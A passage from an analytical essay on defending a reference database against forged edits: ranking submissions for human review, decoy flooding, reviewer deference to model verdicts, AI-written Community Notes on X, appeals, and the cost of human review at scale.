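| 52.3% | 80.8% | 30 |
| 30.3% | 63.2% | 58 |
| 14.6% | 41.7% | 91 |

Halving the number of edits that people review would let through about a fifth of the edits they now reject. The ranking is most useful when reviewers have little time. The top 14.6% contains almost three times as many rejected edits as a random sample of the same size, while for the top 52.3% the ratio is only about one and a half.

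We can learn little about forgeries from these results, because most rejected edits were harmless. A ranking could catch most pointless edits and still miss most clever forgeries. Of the 690 rejected edits the researchers read, more than half offered little real improvement, often just changing the formatting. Another fifth were questions or comments in the wrong place. About a quarter did damage, ranging from mistaken corrections to spam and vandalism.

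The editor's record was the best single clue, but a patient attacker can build a good record. Ignoring the record also works poorly. Three language models from 2024, given only the edit and the editor's comment, caught 24% to 31% of rejected edits in a smaller test, compared with 68% for the feature model.

### A day with 100 reviews

Suppose a database gets 1,000 submissions a day, of which 20 are hostile. The gatekeeper rejects 18 of the hostile ones and would accept the other two. Human reviewers have time to check 100 submissions a day and, to keep the sums simple, recognise every hostile one they see.

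If reviewers pick 100 submissions at random, each of the day's two dangerous forgeries has a 10% chance of review, so they catch an average of 0.2 a day. Now suppose a ranking puts 70% of hostile submissions in the top tenth, and forgeries that fool the gatekeeper are as likely to land there as other hostile submissions. Reviewing the top tenth would then catch an average of 1.4 a day.

The attacker then adds 900 decoys that look as suspicious as the 100 flagged submissions. The decoys can be clumsy forgeries or true changes with odd sources, since the attacker doesn't care what happens to them. Reviewers still have time for only 100 cases, so they reach a tenth of the original 100.

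| How people choose 100 cases | Forgeries caught per day | Forgeries published per day | Published in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| At random | 0.2 | 1.8 | 54 |
| Top tenth of the ranking | 1.4 | 0.6 | 18 |
| From the flagged cases, after 900 decoys | 0.14 | 1.86 | about 56 |

The decoys remove nearly all the benefit of the ranking, assuming the database publishes whatever the gatekeeper accepted and reviewers didn't reach. If it instead holds flagged cases until a person decides, as Wikipedia does on a few protected pages, only the 0.6 forgeries that were never flagged get in. But many honest contributors would have to wait, because reviewers would reach only about nine of the 86 honest submissions flagged each day, and the backlog would grow by 900 cases a day. Waiting is better than publishing forgeries for a founding date, since the old value stays up in the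 meantime, but a long wait for a shop's new opening hours is almost as bad as a rejection.

Decoys are easier to handle in groups. If 300 of them cite the same new website or come from accounts created the same afternoon, a reviewer can examine a few and set the rest aside. The operator can also limit how much of the queue new accounts may fill, and reserve some reviews for the most harmful kinds of change and some for a random sample. An attacker could then fill only one part of the queue.

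The 1.4 figure is also optimistic, because forgeries that the gatekeeper accepts probably look less suspicious than those it rejects, especially if the ranking uses the gatekeeper's own confidence. The ranking should rely on separate information, such as a website's age or the number of origins. Reviewers should concentrate on changes that the gatekeeper would accept. It would reject about 12 or 13 of the 14 hostile submissions in the top tenth anyway, so reviewing those prevents no false acceptances.

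### Reviewers who defer to the model

People don't recognise every forgery, and they may do worse if they have already seen a machine's verdict. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this kind of deference on students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who had to justify each choice in writing accepted 41%. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates (81% without written justification and 86% with it).

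The experiment was small, with 129 students in the main comparison, and revising one's own proposal differs from checking a stranger's founding date. Many of the justifications were superficial. But if reviewers in the example approved 65% of the forgeries they saw, those using the ranking would catch 0.49 a day instead of 1.4. With written justifications, they would catch 0.83. Writing takes time, so reviewers would get through fewer cases. If forgeries were spread evenly through the flagged cases, requiring justifications would be worthwhile as long as it made each review less than about 70% longer.

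Another option is to hide the model's verdict and its argument for it until the reviewer has decided. Tao and colleagues did not test this, but they cite an earlier experiment in which people used AI advice more critically when it arrived after a delay or only on request. The reviewer would still need the submission, the sources and a record of where each source got its information. If the reviewer then disagreed with the model, a second person could look at both sets of reasons. The drawback is that reviewers lose a useful warning whenever the model has spotted something they missed.

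An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to the gatekeeper by planting known forgeries among the cases they review. Without planted cases, a careless reviewer is hard to notice. In the random-review example, somebody who approved everything the gatekeeper accepted would miss a forgery only once in five days. If the operator planted five a day and a reviewer caught 20 of the 25 in a working week, the measured catch rate would be 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. Planted cases take up reviewing time, and they have to resemble real forgeries closely enough that reviewers can't tell which are planted.

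### AI writes and people decide on X

Since 2025, X has let AI accounts write Community Notes, its corrections to posts, while people still rate them. A note appears under a post only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. AI notes also took fewer ratings per displayed note, 304 compared with 908 for human notes.

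These figures measure what raters found helpful, so they are only indirect evidence that the notes were true. They also leave out most notes. Dividing the display rates by the success rates implies that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a final verdict. Many of the others never got enough ratings, and some had support from only one political side. Quality also varied, and for one AI account, raters found only 31.6% of the notes that received a verdict to be helpful.

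The AI share grew quickly after that. Indicator reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It argues that the languages and topics these contributors cover reflect the biases of their setup, and that fact-checking on X now depends on a few anonymous accounts. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, replied that the growing number of visible AI notes shows people value them.

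The most useful feature of this design for a reference database is that an unrated note stays hidden, so a shortage of raters delays corrections but doesn't cause errors to be published. Requiring agreement across political lines could also help with disputed biographies, but it would do little for an obscure founding date, because raters of every political view may trust the same forged page. AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them, so even well-meaning writers can overload the raters, much as the decoys did.

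### Appeals and notice

An operator can correct a mistake on appeal only if somebody notices the mistake. Contributors usually find out when a correct change of theirs is rejected. When a false change is accepted, the submitter is happy with the result, and the person it harms may never see the entry, so contributors' appeals bring up false rejections much more often than false acceptances.

The operator will hear about false acceptances only if it tells the people affected. Google, for example, emails some business owners about edits to their profiles. The notice needs to go to the contact details that were on file before the edit, since a fraudster who takes over a profile may change the email address first. If the subject of an encyclopedia entry has no account and no address on file, a person should check serious accusations before publication, because nobody else is likely to object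 in time.

Advance notice shouldn't give the subject a veto. A politician will probably object to a report of a conviction whether or not it is true, so the reviewer should treat the objection as a claim from someone with a motive and ask for court records or other evidence that the politician doesn't control. The entry can leave out the accusation during this check. Leaving out a product recall while the manufacturer objects would be riskier, so the sensible default may be to publish safety warnings first and label them as disputed.

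As the Croatian Wikipedia case showed, someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal. That person should start by checking the evidence for the published claim. Savage would then not have needed a government press release to get the invented accusation removed.

Attackers can use appeals too, either to flood reviewers or to get true statements taken down for a while. Allowing one appeal per decision, and another only if there is new evidence, limits both. The operator should be careful about using successful appeals to estimate the error rate. If the gatekeeper wrongly rejects 100 changes and only ten contributors appeal, the appeals can reveal at most ten of the mistakes.

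### Can review by people scale?

The main objection to all this is the number of submissions. Google Maps receives about 219,000 suggested updates a day, counting only opening hours, contact details and similar information. At three minutes each, reviewing all of them would take about 1,400 people working eight hours every day. Three minutes is enough to read two links, but not to call a business or visit an archive.

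Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take about 14 people at the same speed, or about 270 if each case took an hour. A company of Google's size can afford either. Many smaller databases get far fewer submissions. Stack Overflow's volunteers reviewed every suggested edit for more than twelve years, an average of nearly 900 a day.

A harder version of the objection is that AI agents can produce submissions faster than any operator can hire reviewers. If flagged cases grow tenfold and the staff doesn't grow, reviewers will see a tenth of the share they saw before, even if nobody intends to overload them. Ranking the cases better helps only until attackers learn to imitate honest submissions. Holding unreviewed changes protects the data but eventually leaves much of the database out of date.

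The operator can then accept fewer submissions instead of reviewing each one less carefully. It can limit how many unresolved changes an account may have, require an official record for certain fields, or close those fields to the public, as Google does for voting sites. These limits will keep out some true corrections. That loss is acceptable for a hospital's emergency number, which the hospital can supply itself, but more serious for the opening hours of a village shop whose owner has never heard of the database.
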